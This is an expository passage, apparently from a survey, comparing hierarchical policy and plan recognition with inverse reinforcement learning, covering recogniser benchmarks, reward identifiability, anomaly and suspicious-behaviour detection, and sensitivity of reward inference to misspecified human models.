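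Suppose someone boils water and then loads a washing machine. The library contains tea, soup and laundry, with prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Tea and soup both start with boiling water, and each goal has only one rule. The explanation "tea and laundry" has a weight of 0.3 × 0.2 × ¼ = 0.015, where the ¼ reflects the two actions available at each of the two steps. "Soup and laundry" has a weight of 0.005. The probability of tea is therefore 0.75, and the probability of laundry is 1. If the person next pours the water onto a tea bag, that rules out the soup explanation. The remaining explanation still includes laundry as an unfinished plan, which an AHMM with a single top-level policy could not represent.

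The factor $1/m_i$ also lets the observer learn from what has not happened yet. In the astronaut example by Goldman and colleagues, the oxygen plan has one step left and the power plan has none. If two unrelated actions are available at every step, the agent has three actions to choose from under the oxygen explanation and two under the power explanation. Each unrelated action then multiplies the weight of the oxygen explanation by 1/3 and that of the power explanation by 1/2. After four unrelated actions, the weight of the oxygen explanation relative to the power explanation has fallen to about a fifth of its earlier value.

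This calculation uses no reward, but it assumes that the agent is equally likely to take any available action. Geib and colleagues chose this assumption because it is simple and takes little computation, and they say that a more detailed model of the agent's choices could replace it.

### The price of listing explanations

The number of explanations can grow exponentially. If each of nine actions could belong to either of two plans, there would be 512 explanations. Yappr ("Yet Another Probabilistic Plan Recognizer"), which Geib and colleagues introduced in 2008, builds as many explanations as PHATT, but each one takes less computation to copy. It keeps only the parts still to be done and a list of the rules used, rather than whole plans.

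Geib and colleagues timed both programs on generated libraries of 100 goals. Each test was a plan of nine actions for one goal.

| Order of the steps within each part of a plan | Yappr, mean time | PHATT, mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Completely fixed | 7.4 ms | 40.7 ms |
| One step must come first | 6.6 ms | 19.3 ms |
| One step must come last | 20.3 ms | 192.7 ms |
| Any order | 15,728 ms | Did not finish |

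Removing the order made Yappr about 2,000 times slower, a much bigger effect than the difference in speed between the programs. Yappr's efficiency also has a drawback, because it must rebuild the full plans before it can answer a question about how the agent is pursuing a goal.

*SLIM* (Mirsky and Gal, 2017) saves time by joining actions into small fragments of plans and connecting these to top-level goals only on request. A fragment such as "preparing eggs" can serve many cake recipes, so the program need not keep a separate explanation for each cake. On 100 generated sequences, SLIM took an average of 0.43 seconds at the fifth action and 4.45 seconds at the ninth, compared with 1.18 and 9.48 for PHATT. Tracing the 100 most probable hypotheses up to their goals added no significant time. The number of hypotheses was still exponential, and SLIM kept slightly more of them than PHATT.

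Mirsky and colleagues compared PHATT with the original version of SBR to measure what a recogniser gains by not handling interleaved plans. This version of SBR marks the observed actions on a single copy of the library and cannot handle interleaving. It processed observations about ten times faster than PHATT. With a library for statistics software used in schools, PHATT produced 6,000 explanations for four actions and SBR produced two, although part of that difference arose because PHATT can use a rule repeatedly within a plan.

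In their generated libraries, interleaving mattered in only 62 of 1,091 runs. This is weak evidence about people, who may look after a child, do the laundry and clean the kitchen all at once. Mirsky and colleagues also found that PHATT could run up to 80% faster in complex libraries if it stored partial plans for reuse. All these experiments measured computation on artificial plans, and none tested how often the programs identify a real person's goals.

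Unlike the AHMM, these recognisers use libraries that specify which steps make up a plan, but not when an action is possible or what it changes. An observer using them therefore cannot take into account that a door is locked or that a step has failed. The recognisers also take each observed action as given, whereas the AHMM allows for camera errors that put the person in the wrong cell.

### Turning recognition into planning

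Hierarchical task networks combine rules for breaking down tasks with a description of the world. A compound task such as "make soup" has one or more methods, each replacing it with smaller tasks, some of them in a required order. The lowest-level tasks are actions, each with conditions that must hold before it and effects on the state. Planning programs use these networks to find a sequence of actions that carries out a given task.

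Recognition runs the other way, but Höller, Behnke and colleagues, in *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning*, rewrite it so that an unmodified planner can solve it:

1. They add a new top-level task with one method for each candidate goal, so that the planner has to pick a goal.
2. They make a numbered copy of each observed action, which the planner can use only after the copy before it.
3. They add a final action that is possible only after the last numbered copy.

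Any plan the planner finds must therefore begin with the observed actions, and the goal it picked is the answer. If the observer may have missed some actions, the planner can insert others between the observed ones. One run covers all the candidate goals, whereas most methods that recognise goals with a planner need a separate run for each. A candidate can also consist of several unordered tasks whose steps can interleave.

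Höller and colleagues tested this on 100 plans from each of two collections. The first, Monroe, is a disaster-response domain with nearly 2,000 different goals. In the second, a kitchen domain, an agent cooks meals that combine an average of 4.27 goals, and one meal has more than $2 \times 10^{37}$ possible orderings. No recogniser could list them all, but the planner has to find only one that fits.

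| | Monroe | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, all actions seen | 84% | 99% |
| Median time, all actions seen | 43 s | 3.7 s |
| Problems solved, 20% of actions missing | 61% | 85% |

"Solved" means that the planner found a goal that fits, even if it was the wrong one. In Monroe, the goal was correct in 86.4% of the solved cases in which the observer had seen at least seven-eighths of the plan. Some errors were unavoidable. For example, one goal was to provide heating for a particular person, but the actions named only the place, so the observer could not tell which of two people living there was meant.

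The recogniser returns a single goal and plan without a probability. The agent does not have to act optimally, since it can follow any plan that the methods allow, but the planner tends to find short plans. A single action that fits none of a goal's methods rules that goal out completely. For example, if the library's soup recipe does not include a plate, the recogniser rejects soup when someone picks up an onion, chops it and then picks up a plate.

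*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) replaces this yes-or-no test with a probability for each goal. Its system multiplies the probabilities of the methods chosen, the order in which the agent carries out the actions, and the observations given how far the agent may have got. An extension allows for actions that do not belong to the goal, so the plate no longer rules out soup. The system evaluates only a limited number of likely hypotheses to keep the computation manageable. It recognised goals better than Höller and colleagues' system on two sets of test problems.

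Unlike the AHMM, this way of setting the probabilities assumes that the agent chooses among the methods for a task by Boltzmann rationality, with a cost, such as the number of subtasks, in place of a reward. With $\beta = 1$, a recipe with three subtasks is treated as about 7.4 times as likely as one with five, even if this cook always uses the longer one. The rest of the calculation needs only some probability for each method, so an observer who has recordings of the cook could instead count how often the cook used each method.

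## Which behaviours can be tracked once reward and optimality are left out

Bui and colleagues argued that omitting reward and optimality leaves their model open to "arbitrary agent's behaviours". The definition of a policy supports this because it puts almost no conditions on the selection probabilities. A designer can set the probability of any applicable choice to match people's behaviour. Whether this covers more behaviour than a reward-based observer can handle depends on which rewards that observer considers.

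Suppose the observer considers only one kind of reward, in which the person wants to reach their office and each step reduces the reward by one unit. Two corridors lead there, and one is four steps longer. With β = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person takes the longer corridor with probability 0.018. Lowering β raises this probability, but never above 0.5. If the person takes the longer corridor on nine mornings out of ten, that record has a probability of at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under this model. Under a library policy that selects the longer corridor with probability 0.9, the record's probability is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, which is about 40 times as high.

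People can make some serious mistakes more often than minor ones, whereas Boltzmann rationality assumes that worse mistakes are rarer. Someone whose office has moved may often walk all the way to the old one but almost never open the cupboard next to the new one. A policy library can give the long walk a probability of 0.1 and opening the cupboard a probability of 0.001. It can also describe a guard who has to check every room in a fixed order, or a person who tries a locked door before turning back, without treating the extra steps as noise around a shortest path.

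Some policies, such as "walk around" in the laboratory experiment, have no destination. Others cover a whole routine, such as going to a server and then to the printer. Bui and colleagues note that different groups of laboratory users might each need their own policies of this kind.

### A reward for every policy

The advantage disappears, at least for a single level of policies, if the observer may assume any reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, because every course of action yields the same total reward. Assuming that the agent acts optimally then rules out no behaviour, so it does not help predict what the agent will do.

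Boltzmann rationality does give predictions, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that a suitable reward can make these match any policy π that gives every action some probability. They use a version in which the agent expects to go on choosing in the same noisy way. The value of a state is then a "soft" maximum over the actions. With β = 1,

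$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sigma_a(s,s')\,V(s') \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

and the agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$. Now let the reward be the logarithm of the policy, $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$:

1. Suppose that the soft value $V$ is zero in every state. The future then adds nothing, so $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
2. The soft value of each state is $\log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$. The probabilities add up to one, so this is $\log 1 = 0$, as supposed.
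3. The agent therefore chooses $a$ with probability $\exp\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) - 0\big) = \pi(a \mid s)$.

No other soft value is possible. With this reward,

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} \sigma_a(s,s')\,V(s')\Big)$$

If $M$ is the highest soft value of any state, the right-hand side is at most $\gamma M$, so $M \le \gamma M$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $M$ cannot be positive. By the same argument, the lowest soft value cannot be negative, so every soft value is zero.

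For other positive values of β, the reward is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ divided by β. For the formula in the first section, where the agent expects to act optimally later on, we also subtract the reward of each state's most likely action from all the rewards in that state. The best reward in every state is then zero, so the optimal value of every state is also zero, and the agent again follows π.

For the person who takes the longer corridor nine times in ten, the log-policy reward is −0.105 for the longer corridor and −2.303 for the shorter one. A Boltzmann-rational agent with these rewards would also take the longer corridor nine times in ten, so the reward only restates the habit as a preference. Log-policy rewards can reproduce any policy exactly unless it gives some action a probability of zero, which would need a reward of minus infinity. Even then, a very low probability is usually close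 enough.

Many other rewards would do as well. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \sigma_a(s,s')\,v(s')$$

also produces π, and Cao and colleagues prove that there are no others. In a world of 25 cells with four actions in each, a reward function consists of 100 numbers. The policy supplies only 75, because the four probabilities in each cell add up to one, which leaves 25 numbers free. If the observer also has to infer how rational the agent is, the ambiguity is greater still.

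Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the same result for continuous states and add a least-squares rule for choosing one of the possible rewards. Their method estimates the policy from recorded behaviour, then calculates the reward from that policy. An observer who only wants to recognise the behaviour could stop after estimating the policy.

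A reward is more useful if it predicts what the agent will do when circumstances change, which is why Cao and colleagues want to know the agent's real one. The log-policy reward doesn't help with this, because the three steps above hold whatever effects the actions have. If builders made the longer corridor ten times as long, a reward for reaching the office would predict a change of route. The log-policy reward would still predict that the person takes that corridor nine times in ten, as would a table of selection probabilities.

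### Restricted and unrestricted rewards

Reward-based observers avoid this emptiness by restricting the rewards they consider, for example to a short list of goals or a weighted sum of a few features such as distance and time. An observer who considers four exits and a single β has four families of policies, each with one adjustable number, whereas an unrestricted policy for 25 cells has 75 such numbers. The restriction lets the observer predict much from a few steps, but it also prevents the observer from describing the morning habit.

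A milder restriction is that the reward may depend on the state but not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward can produce a policy only if some function $v$ satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a_0 \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(\sigma_a(s,s') - \sigma_{a_0}(s,s')\big)\, v(s')$$

for every state and action, where $a_0$ is any fixed action and β is again 1. For 25 cells and four actions, that makes 75 equations in 25 unknowns, so most policies fail the test.

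For example, a person at a locked door can try the handle or stand still. Either action leaves them in the same cell, so the right-hand side is zero, which implies that they choose the two equally often. If they actually try the handle nine times as often, no reward that depends only on the cell can explain it. The observer would have to let the reward depend on the action or add to the state whether the person has tried the handle.

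The 2002 claim therefore applies to observers who restrict the reward, as nearly all do in practice. A library is also a restriction, but unlike a list of goals, it limits what people may do rather than what they may want.

### What the hidden sub-policy adds

Policy hierarchies can also reproduce behaviour that depends on a hidden sub-policy, like that of the walker who crossed the same cell in different directions on Monday and Tuesday. A single policy over cells cannot reproduce this behaviour, and neither can any fixed reward over cells and actions, however the observer restricts the reward.

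Sub-policies can describe behaviour much better than a single policy. Suppose someone paces up and down a corridor of ten cells, turning only at the ends. In the eight middle cells, half of their steps go each way, so the best single policy gives each direction a probability of 0.5 there. Under that policy, crossing the middle without turning has a probability of 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, although this person does it every time. Two sub-policies, "walk to the east end" and "walk to the west end", describe the pacing almost perfectly.

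This advantage comes from the hidden sub-policy, not the missing reward. If the state includes the current sub-policy, and choosing or stopping a sub-policy counts as an action, the log-policy reward works again. While "walk to the east end" is running, a step east has a reward close to zero and a step west has a very low one. A designer can decide separately whether to omit the reward and whether to use a hierarchy.

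### Behaviour outside the library

In practice, library methods can track arbitrary behaviour only if somebody has put that behaviour into the library. Zhang and colleagues count the need to list the plans, explicitly or implicitly, among the main limits of these methods. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies the same problem for a program that has to work with unfamiliar agents. The program assigns probabilities to a small set of the infinitely many possible behaviours. These probabilities always add up to one, even if every behaviour in the set is wrong.

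For example, a library contains two policies, which select the longer corridor with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The person actually takes it with probability 0.6. An observer initially considers the two policies equally likely. After 100 mornings, on 60 of which the person takes the longer corridor, the observer gives the first policy a probability of 0.999. The observer is now almost certain of a wrong policy and expects the person to take the longer corridor on nine mornings out of ten.

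Bayes' rule favours the policy in the library that gives the observed behaviour the highest average log probability. That policy is the closest match in this sense, but it may still be a poor one. More data make the observer more confident in the policy without making it a better match.

Albrecht and colleagues build on a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer (1993), which gives a condition under which such an observer's predictions approach the truth. Roughly, the observer must assign some probability to everything that can happen. The example fails this condition because the long-run share has zero probability of settling at 60% under either policy, even though neither policy rules out any particular sequence of mornings.

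### Noticing that nothing fits

The observer can check whether the behaviour is typical of the favoured policy. A policy that selects the longer corridor with probability 0.9 should do so on about 90 mornings in 100, with a standard deviation of 3. If the agent took that corridor on only 60 mornings, the count is ten standard deviations too low.

Any particular long sequence of actions is improbable, so a low probability alone doesn't show that a sequence is odd. If a "walk around" policy chooses each of the four directions with probability ¼, every ten-step sequence has the same probability, about one in a million, including ten steps north in a row. To notice that ten steps north is odd, the observer has to check something else, such as how often each direction occurs.

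Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, turn this idea into an automatic test. They point out that the usual probabilities rank the hypotheses without showing whether any of them is correct. Their program tests each hypothesis separately by using it to simulate many action sequences. It scores these and the real sequence in several ways, and rejects the hypothesis if the real scores are very unusual compared with the simulated ones. One score compares the probability of each action taken with that of the most likely action. Another compares how often each action occurred with how often the hypothesis predicted it.

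The first trials of the test used agents whose action probabilities were drawn at random for each step. In 1,000 simulated runs of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one, the test often made the right decision at nearly 100% of steps. The score based on frequencies did very badly by itself, because the random behaviours all used each action about equally often in the long run. But if a hypothesis makes four directions equally likely and the agent goes north ten times in a row, that score would detect the mismatch and the score based on the most likely action would not, which is a good reason to combine several scores.

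The test did worse on agents that adapt to another player in simple games. It usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. Some of an agent's behaviour may appear only in response to moves the other player never makes, and a hypothesis that is wrong only about that behaviour looks correct. The test did considerably better when the other player moved at random, which revealed more of the agent's behaviour. An observer who only watches cannot provoke new behaviour in this way, so no test on existing recordings can show that a person would behave unusually in a room they have never entered.

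The test also assumes that the hypothesis depends only on what the observer knows for certain. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy leave noisy observations, which are normal for robots and cameras, to later work. An observer using an AHMM would also have to simulate the camera's errors. A poor fit might then be due to a wrong camera model, or to someone having locked a door, rather than to the person following an unknown policy.

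In a hierarchy, the level at which the observer looks also matters. Suppose someone crosses five rooms in the usual way, but in each room goes to a door that their wing-level policy selects with probability 0.2 instead of one that it selects with probability 0.8. If the crossings take 30 steps in total, and the steps vary as much as those of the walker in the first section, the log probability of the whole path is only about 1.3 standard deviations below its expected value, which would not attract attention. But the probability of the five door choices alone is only 0.0003.

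The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) suggests that the observer can replace a model that keeps failing such tests. The observer can also fall back on a rational planner for goals that the library does not cover.

### A policy for everything else

The observer can also add a catch-all policy that spreads its probability over everything the agent might do. Suppose the observer instead has only the two policies from the first section, for the north door and the east door. Under both, the walker stays in the same cell with probability 0.1 at each step. The walker takes one step north, which raises the probability of the north door to 0.8, and then sits down. Staying put is equally likely under both policies, so an hour later the observer still gives the north door a probability of 0.8.

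We can add a catch-all policy that gives a probability of 0.2 to each of the four neighbouring cells and to staying put, and start it at a probability of 0.01. Each observation of the seated walker doubles the catch-all's weight relative to the other two policies. Its probability is 0.53 after eight such observations and 0.95 after twelve.

A higher starting probability would make the observer notice sooner, but also give up too easily on people who only pause. The general travel model that Liao and colleagues ran alongside their learned one was this kind of catch-all. It could show that the person had left their routine, but not where they were going instead.

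*Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite convention, in which the observer treats unknown behaviour as not directed at a given goal. The observer has a sample of complete plans, some of which reach that goal. To find the probability that the agent is pursuing the goal, the observer takes the sampled plans that begin with the observed actions and divides the total weight of those that reach the goal by the total weight of them all. If no sampled plan begins with the observed actions, the probability is zero.

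Rosa and colleagues use this calculation to guide a program's search for a plan. If it wrongly gives zero, the program only overlooks one route. But if an observer used the same convention to track people, it would conclude that someone taking an unfamiliar route to the exit was not going there.

### New goals and suspicious behaviour

Lists of goals can also go out of date. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) provides software for testing recognisers that receive new sets of candidate goals over time. Four of the six included methods can adapt to new goals in practice. This helps when somebody can supply the new list, but the recogniser must still choose a goal from the current list and cannot answer that none of them fits.

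In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka distinguish two approaches for security applications. An observer can look for behaviour known to be suspect, such as leaving a suitcase in a crowded area, which requires a library entry for that behaviour. The observer can also look for anomalies, which requires a good library of normal behaviour and a way to detect behaviour that does not fit it.

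*Activity Recognition and Abnormality Detection with the Switching Hidden Semi-Markov Model*, by Duong, Bui and colleagues, applies the second approach to everyday activities at home. Their hierarchical model also represents how long each activity usually lasts. If the stopping probability were constant, an unusually long visit to a noticeboard would hardly stand out, but a model that has learned the usual durations would flag it. Training required no examples of abnormal behaviour, and the model detected abnormality better than both a version without a hierarchy and a hierarchical hidden Markov model.

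What people themselves find suspicious is the subject of Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, published in 2026. They start from a recogniser that assumes roughly rational behaviour and note that, when an agent does not behave rationally, such a recogniser can only flag the problem. They then define three kinds of behaviour in terms of "risky" goals, which are the ones the observer fears:

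- In obfuscation, a risky goal and some other goal look about equally likely.
- In loitering, the agent stays near a risky goal, standing still or returning to the same places.
- In deception, some other goal looks at least as likely as the agent's real one.

Masters and colleagues define "near" by calculating, for each goal, a distance within which the recogniser is certain to rank that goal first. If two goals are ten steps apart and each is ten steps from the start, the distance is five steps. A loiterer stays at about that distance from the feared goal, where it can always reach the goal but an observer can never be certain that it will.

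Thirty participants watched videos of agents in three settings and pressed a button when they became suspicious. They found the generated behaviours significantly more suspicious than efficient plans, and loitering stayed suspicious the longest. Obfuscation and deception often delayed suspicion, even when the agent came close to a risky goal. The study measured people's reactions, not a recogniser's accuracy, but it shows which behaviours a library for surveillance ought to include. Loitering is easy to add because it is close to the "walk around" policy that Bui and colleagues used.

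Deception is harder to track. The method in Masters and colleagues repeatedly sends the agent halfway to its real goal and then towards a random place, until it is close to the real goal. Each leg looks like an ordinary walk, so an observer who checks only the lowest level would see nothing wrong. The observer might detect the deception from the sequence of destinations if the library contains good probabilities for what people usually do next. But a deceiver who follows a common routine and departs from it only at the last moment would fit the library at every level until then.

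## Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

An observer whose library has no suitable policy can try to infer what the agent wants and work out its behaviour from that. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would lead to the recorded behaviour. In most versions, the observer repeats these steps:

1. Propose a reward function, often a weighted sum of features such as distance and noise.
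2. Solve for the policy that an agent with this reward would follow, assuming, for example, Boltzmann rationality.
3. Compare that policy with the recorded behaviour.
4. Adjust the reward to reduce the difference, then return to step 2.

Suppose a person can walk to the office by either of two equally long corridors, and takes the one with windows on eight mornings out of ten. The observer assumes β = 1 and wants to find $w$, the reward for walking past the windows. If the first guess is $w = 0$, the observer predicts that a Boltzmann-rational person would take each corridor half the time. The actual share for the windowed corridor is 0.3 higher, so the observer raises $w$ to 0.3, which gives a predicted share of 0.57. The next adjustment raises $w$ to 0.53 and the predicted share to 0.63. The adjustments converge to $w = 1.39$, where the predicted share is 0.8.

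Solving for the policy is easy here because the person makes only one choice. In a whole building, the observer has to calculate the long-run value of every action in every cell, and repeat this after each adjustment. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, describe IRL as extremely computationally demanding for this reason.

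### Scoring a reward

Ng and Russell formalised inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 as a search for the reward under which the recorded policy beats every alternative by a margin, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Most later work uses a probability model instead.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives each candidate reward $R$ a probability based on the recorded states and actions:

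$$\Pr(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \Pr(R) \prod_t \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s_t,a')\big)}$$

In the corridor example, an observer who initially considers $w = 0$ and $w = 1.39$ equally likely would give $w = 1.39$ a probability of 0.87 after the ten mornings.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, scores whole paths. The probability of a path $\tau$ is

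$$\Pr(\tau \mid R) = \frac{1}{Z_R}\,\mu(s_0) \prod_t \sigma_{a_t}(s_t,s_{t+1})\, \exp\big(R(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

where $\mu(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state and $Z_R$ makes the probabilities of all possible paths add up to one. If actions always succeed, a path's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. The observer chooses the reward that makes the recorded paths most probable. The difficulty is $Z_R$, because even a small building has an enormous number of possible paths.

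Policy recognition also multiplies the probabilities of the agent's choices, but it gets them from the library.

| | Policy recognition | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer assumes | The library contains policies close to the agent's | The candidate rewards include one close to the agent's, and a known rule connects reward to behaviour |
| What the observer computes for each hypothesis | The probability of the recorded steps | The policy for that reward, then the probability of the recorded steps |
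| What the observer gets | Probabilities for the policies now running at each level | A reward function, or a probability for each candidate |
| What data the observer needs | Recordings of the situations of interest, or probabilities set by hand | Recordings that distinguish the candidate rewards, and usually a model of what every action does in every state |

If there is one candidate reward for reaching each exit, Bayesian IRL also gives a probability for each exit. But its standard form has no sub-policies, so it cannot infer which way the walker means to leave the wing.

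### A locked door

The strongest reason to infer a reward is that the observer can use it to predict what the agent will do in situations where nobody has yet watched it. Suppose someone always reaches the office through the same door, and one morning the door is locked. They can cross the courtyard, which takes 14 steps, or go through the basement, which takes 18, but they have never taken either route. If the observer has inferred that this person wants to reach the office and loses one unit of reward with each step, planning with β = 1 gives the courtyard a probability of 0.98.

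A policy library learned from this person's morning journeys has no useful entry for the detour. In the cells by the door, its tables still give a high probability to walking through it. In the courtyard, the tables contain only the small number that the observer added to every count, so they predict random movement. A hierarchy helps if it already includes a sub-policy for crossing the courtyard, learned from other people's journeys, but someone must still set the probability that this person selects it.

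A reward can also be much shorter than a table of choices. Ng and Russell gave this as a reason for inferring one, calling it "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" (quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). However, the prediction about the courtyard depends on the person knowing both detours and comparing their lengths, which a planner assumes.

### Why one environment is not enough

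The observer can replan correctly only with the right reward, and many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a door at a junction leads to the office and a corridor leads to the canteen. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 nearly always takes the door. They may value being in the office at 10 units, which makes the door worth 9 to them at the junction. Or they may place no value on being in the office but get 9 units from going through the door. The action values at the junction are the same in both cases, so the observer cannot tell the two explanations apart from recordings made there.

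If builders then swap the rooms, so that the corridor leads to the office, someone who values the office will take the corridor, while someone who enjoys the door will keep using the door. Recordings from before and after the swap would therefore show which reward explains the behaviour. The observer could also rule out enjoyment of the door beforehand by allowing only rewards for being in a place.

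The effect is large in experiments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generated sets of ten small environments that shared a reward but differed in what the actions did. The environments differed from one another to a similar degree in some sets and unevenly in others. Each method learned from 100 recordings of a simulated expert, then acted in 1,000 new environments. The table shows each method's shortfall from the expert in the worst of these new environments, multiplied by 100.

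| What the method learned | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| A policy, from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| A reward, from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| A policy, from many environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| A reward, from all ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| A reward, from environments that the learner chose | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred slightly worse than a copied policy. When the environments differed evenly, most of the later improvement came from varied recordings, since a single policy learned from many environments did nearly as well as a reward. When they differed unevenly, the reward clearly outperformed both kinds of copied policy, but only if the learner could choose where to watch the expert.

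In a second test, with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose its mazes did as well with 20 recordings as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal, because the expert's aimless walking there showed that all the ordinary cells were worth the same. Someone who only watches people in a building cannot choose the layout in this way and has to wait for it to change, for example when a door is locked.

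The simulated experts in these experiments followed exactly the behaviour model that the learner assumed, and the learner used the correct β. The errors in the table therefore come from ambiguity and limited data, not from a wrong assumption about the agent's rationality.

### Splitting a policy into wants and planning

If the observer does not know how the agent plans, the ambiguity becomes much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the policy has to find the planner and the reward that produced it. For the person who takes the longer corridor every morning, all of these pairs fit:

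| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | To walk down the longer corridor |
| Takes the worst action | To avoid the longer corridor |
| Takes the longer corridor whatever they want | Nothing in particular |
| Follows a habit in the morning and otherwise plans sensibly | To reach the office quickly |

Every reward fits every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. The paper's main contribution is to show that the observer cannot solve this problem by preferring simple explanations.

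Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a short program can build each of the first three pairs in the table. To build the first, for example, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
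3. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits, and a preference for simplicity cannot rule them out.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because someone who plans to maximise a reward acts the same everywhere as someone who plans to minimise its negative. The proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

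Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the explanation most people would accept, like the fourth one in the table, is more complex than the others. They argue for this but don't prove it. A full account of a person's biases would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price the person will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds.

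They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and cannot infer these assumptions from behaviour alone. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, but the authors consider it too strong because people's mistakes are often systematic.

None of this affects an observer who wants only the policy. In the argument, the observer already knows the whole policy, and every pair in the table predicts that the person will take the longer corridor tomorrow. An observer with a policy library has to estimate the probabilities from limited recordings, but more recordings reduce the error. This observer also faces a separate ambiguity about how to divide the behaviour into sub-policies. If the longer corridor is closed and nobody knows what the person would do in that case, the pairs may give different predictions, so the split between wants and planning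 matters again.

### When the assumed rationality is wrong

Most IRL methods assume a planner. If the assumption is wrong, they usually still return a reward, since almost any policy has a reward that fits it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this reward need not be the agent's own.

How wrong the inferred reward can be depends on which assumption about the agent is mistaken. A wrong β may do no harm, because only the product of β and the reward affects the agent's choices. An observer who assumes β = 2 for a person with β = 1 infers a reward half as large, which expresses the same preferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) count two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and by this standard a wrong β causes no error.

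That result assumes unlimited data and a reward of unknown size. With limited data, β matters. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its method in gridworlds on four kinds of expert, from random to optimal, using all four corresponding values of β for each. With few recordings, the method worked best when it assumed a less rational expert than the real one. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was generally safer than overestimating it.

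Mistakes about the discount factor or the effects of actions are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or effects of actions are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance at which two rewards have almost nothing in common.

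For example, suppose going through a door gives a person a reward of −900 now and 1,000 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.90, the person is indifferent to going through it. An observer who knows the later reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 would infer from this indifference that the immediate reward is −910. With that reward and the person's real discount factor, going through the door would have a value of −10, and a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would almost never do it.

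A tiny error in the observed policy can be just as harmful. If β = 1 and one door is worth 0.01 units more than another, the person takes it with probability 0.5025, compared with 0.4975 if it is worth 0.01 units less. The observer would need about 40,000 choices to reduce the standard error of the observed share to 0.0025, and with fewer could easily infer the opposite preference.

These are worst cases, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, argue that typical cases are much better. They too construct small biases that lead to very large errors, but they also prove a bound:

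$$\operatorname{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \operatorname{E}_s\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters of the reward, $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the observer's model predicts for the true reward. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the person visits. The bound requires each action's probability to respond to the reward in a regular way, with a strength of at least $c$. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become attractive again as the parameter rises further.

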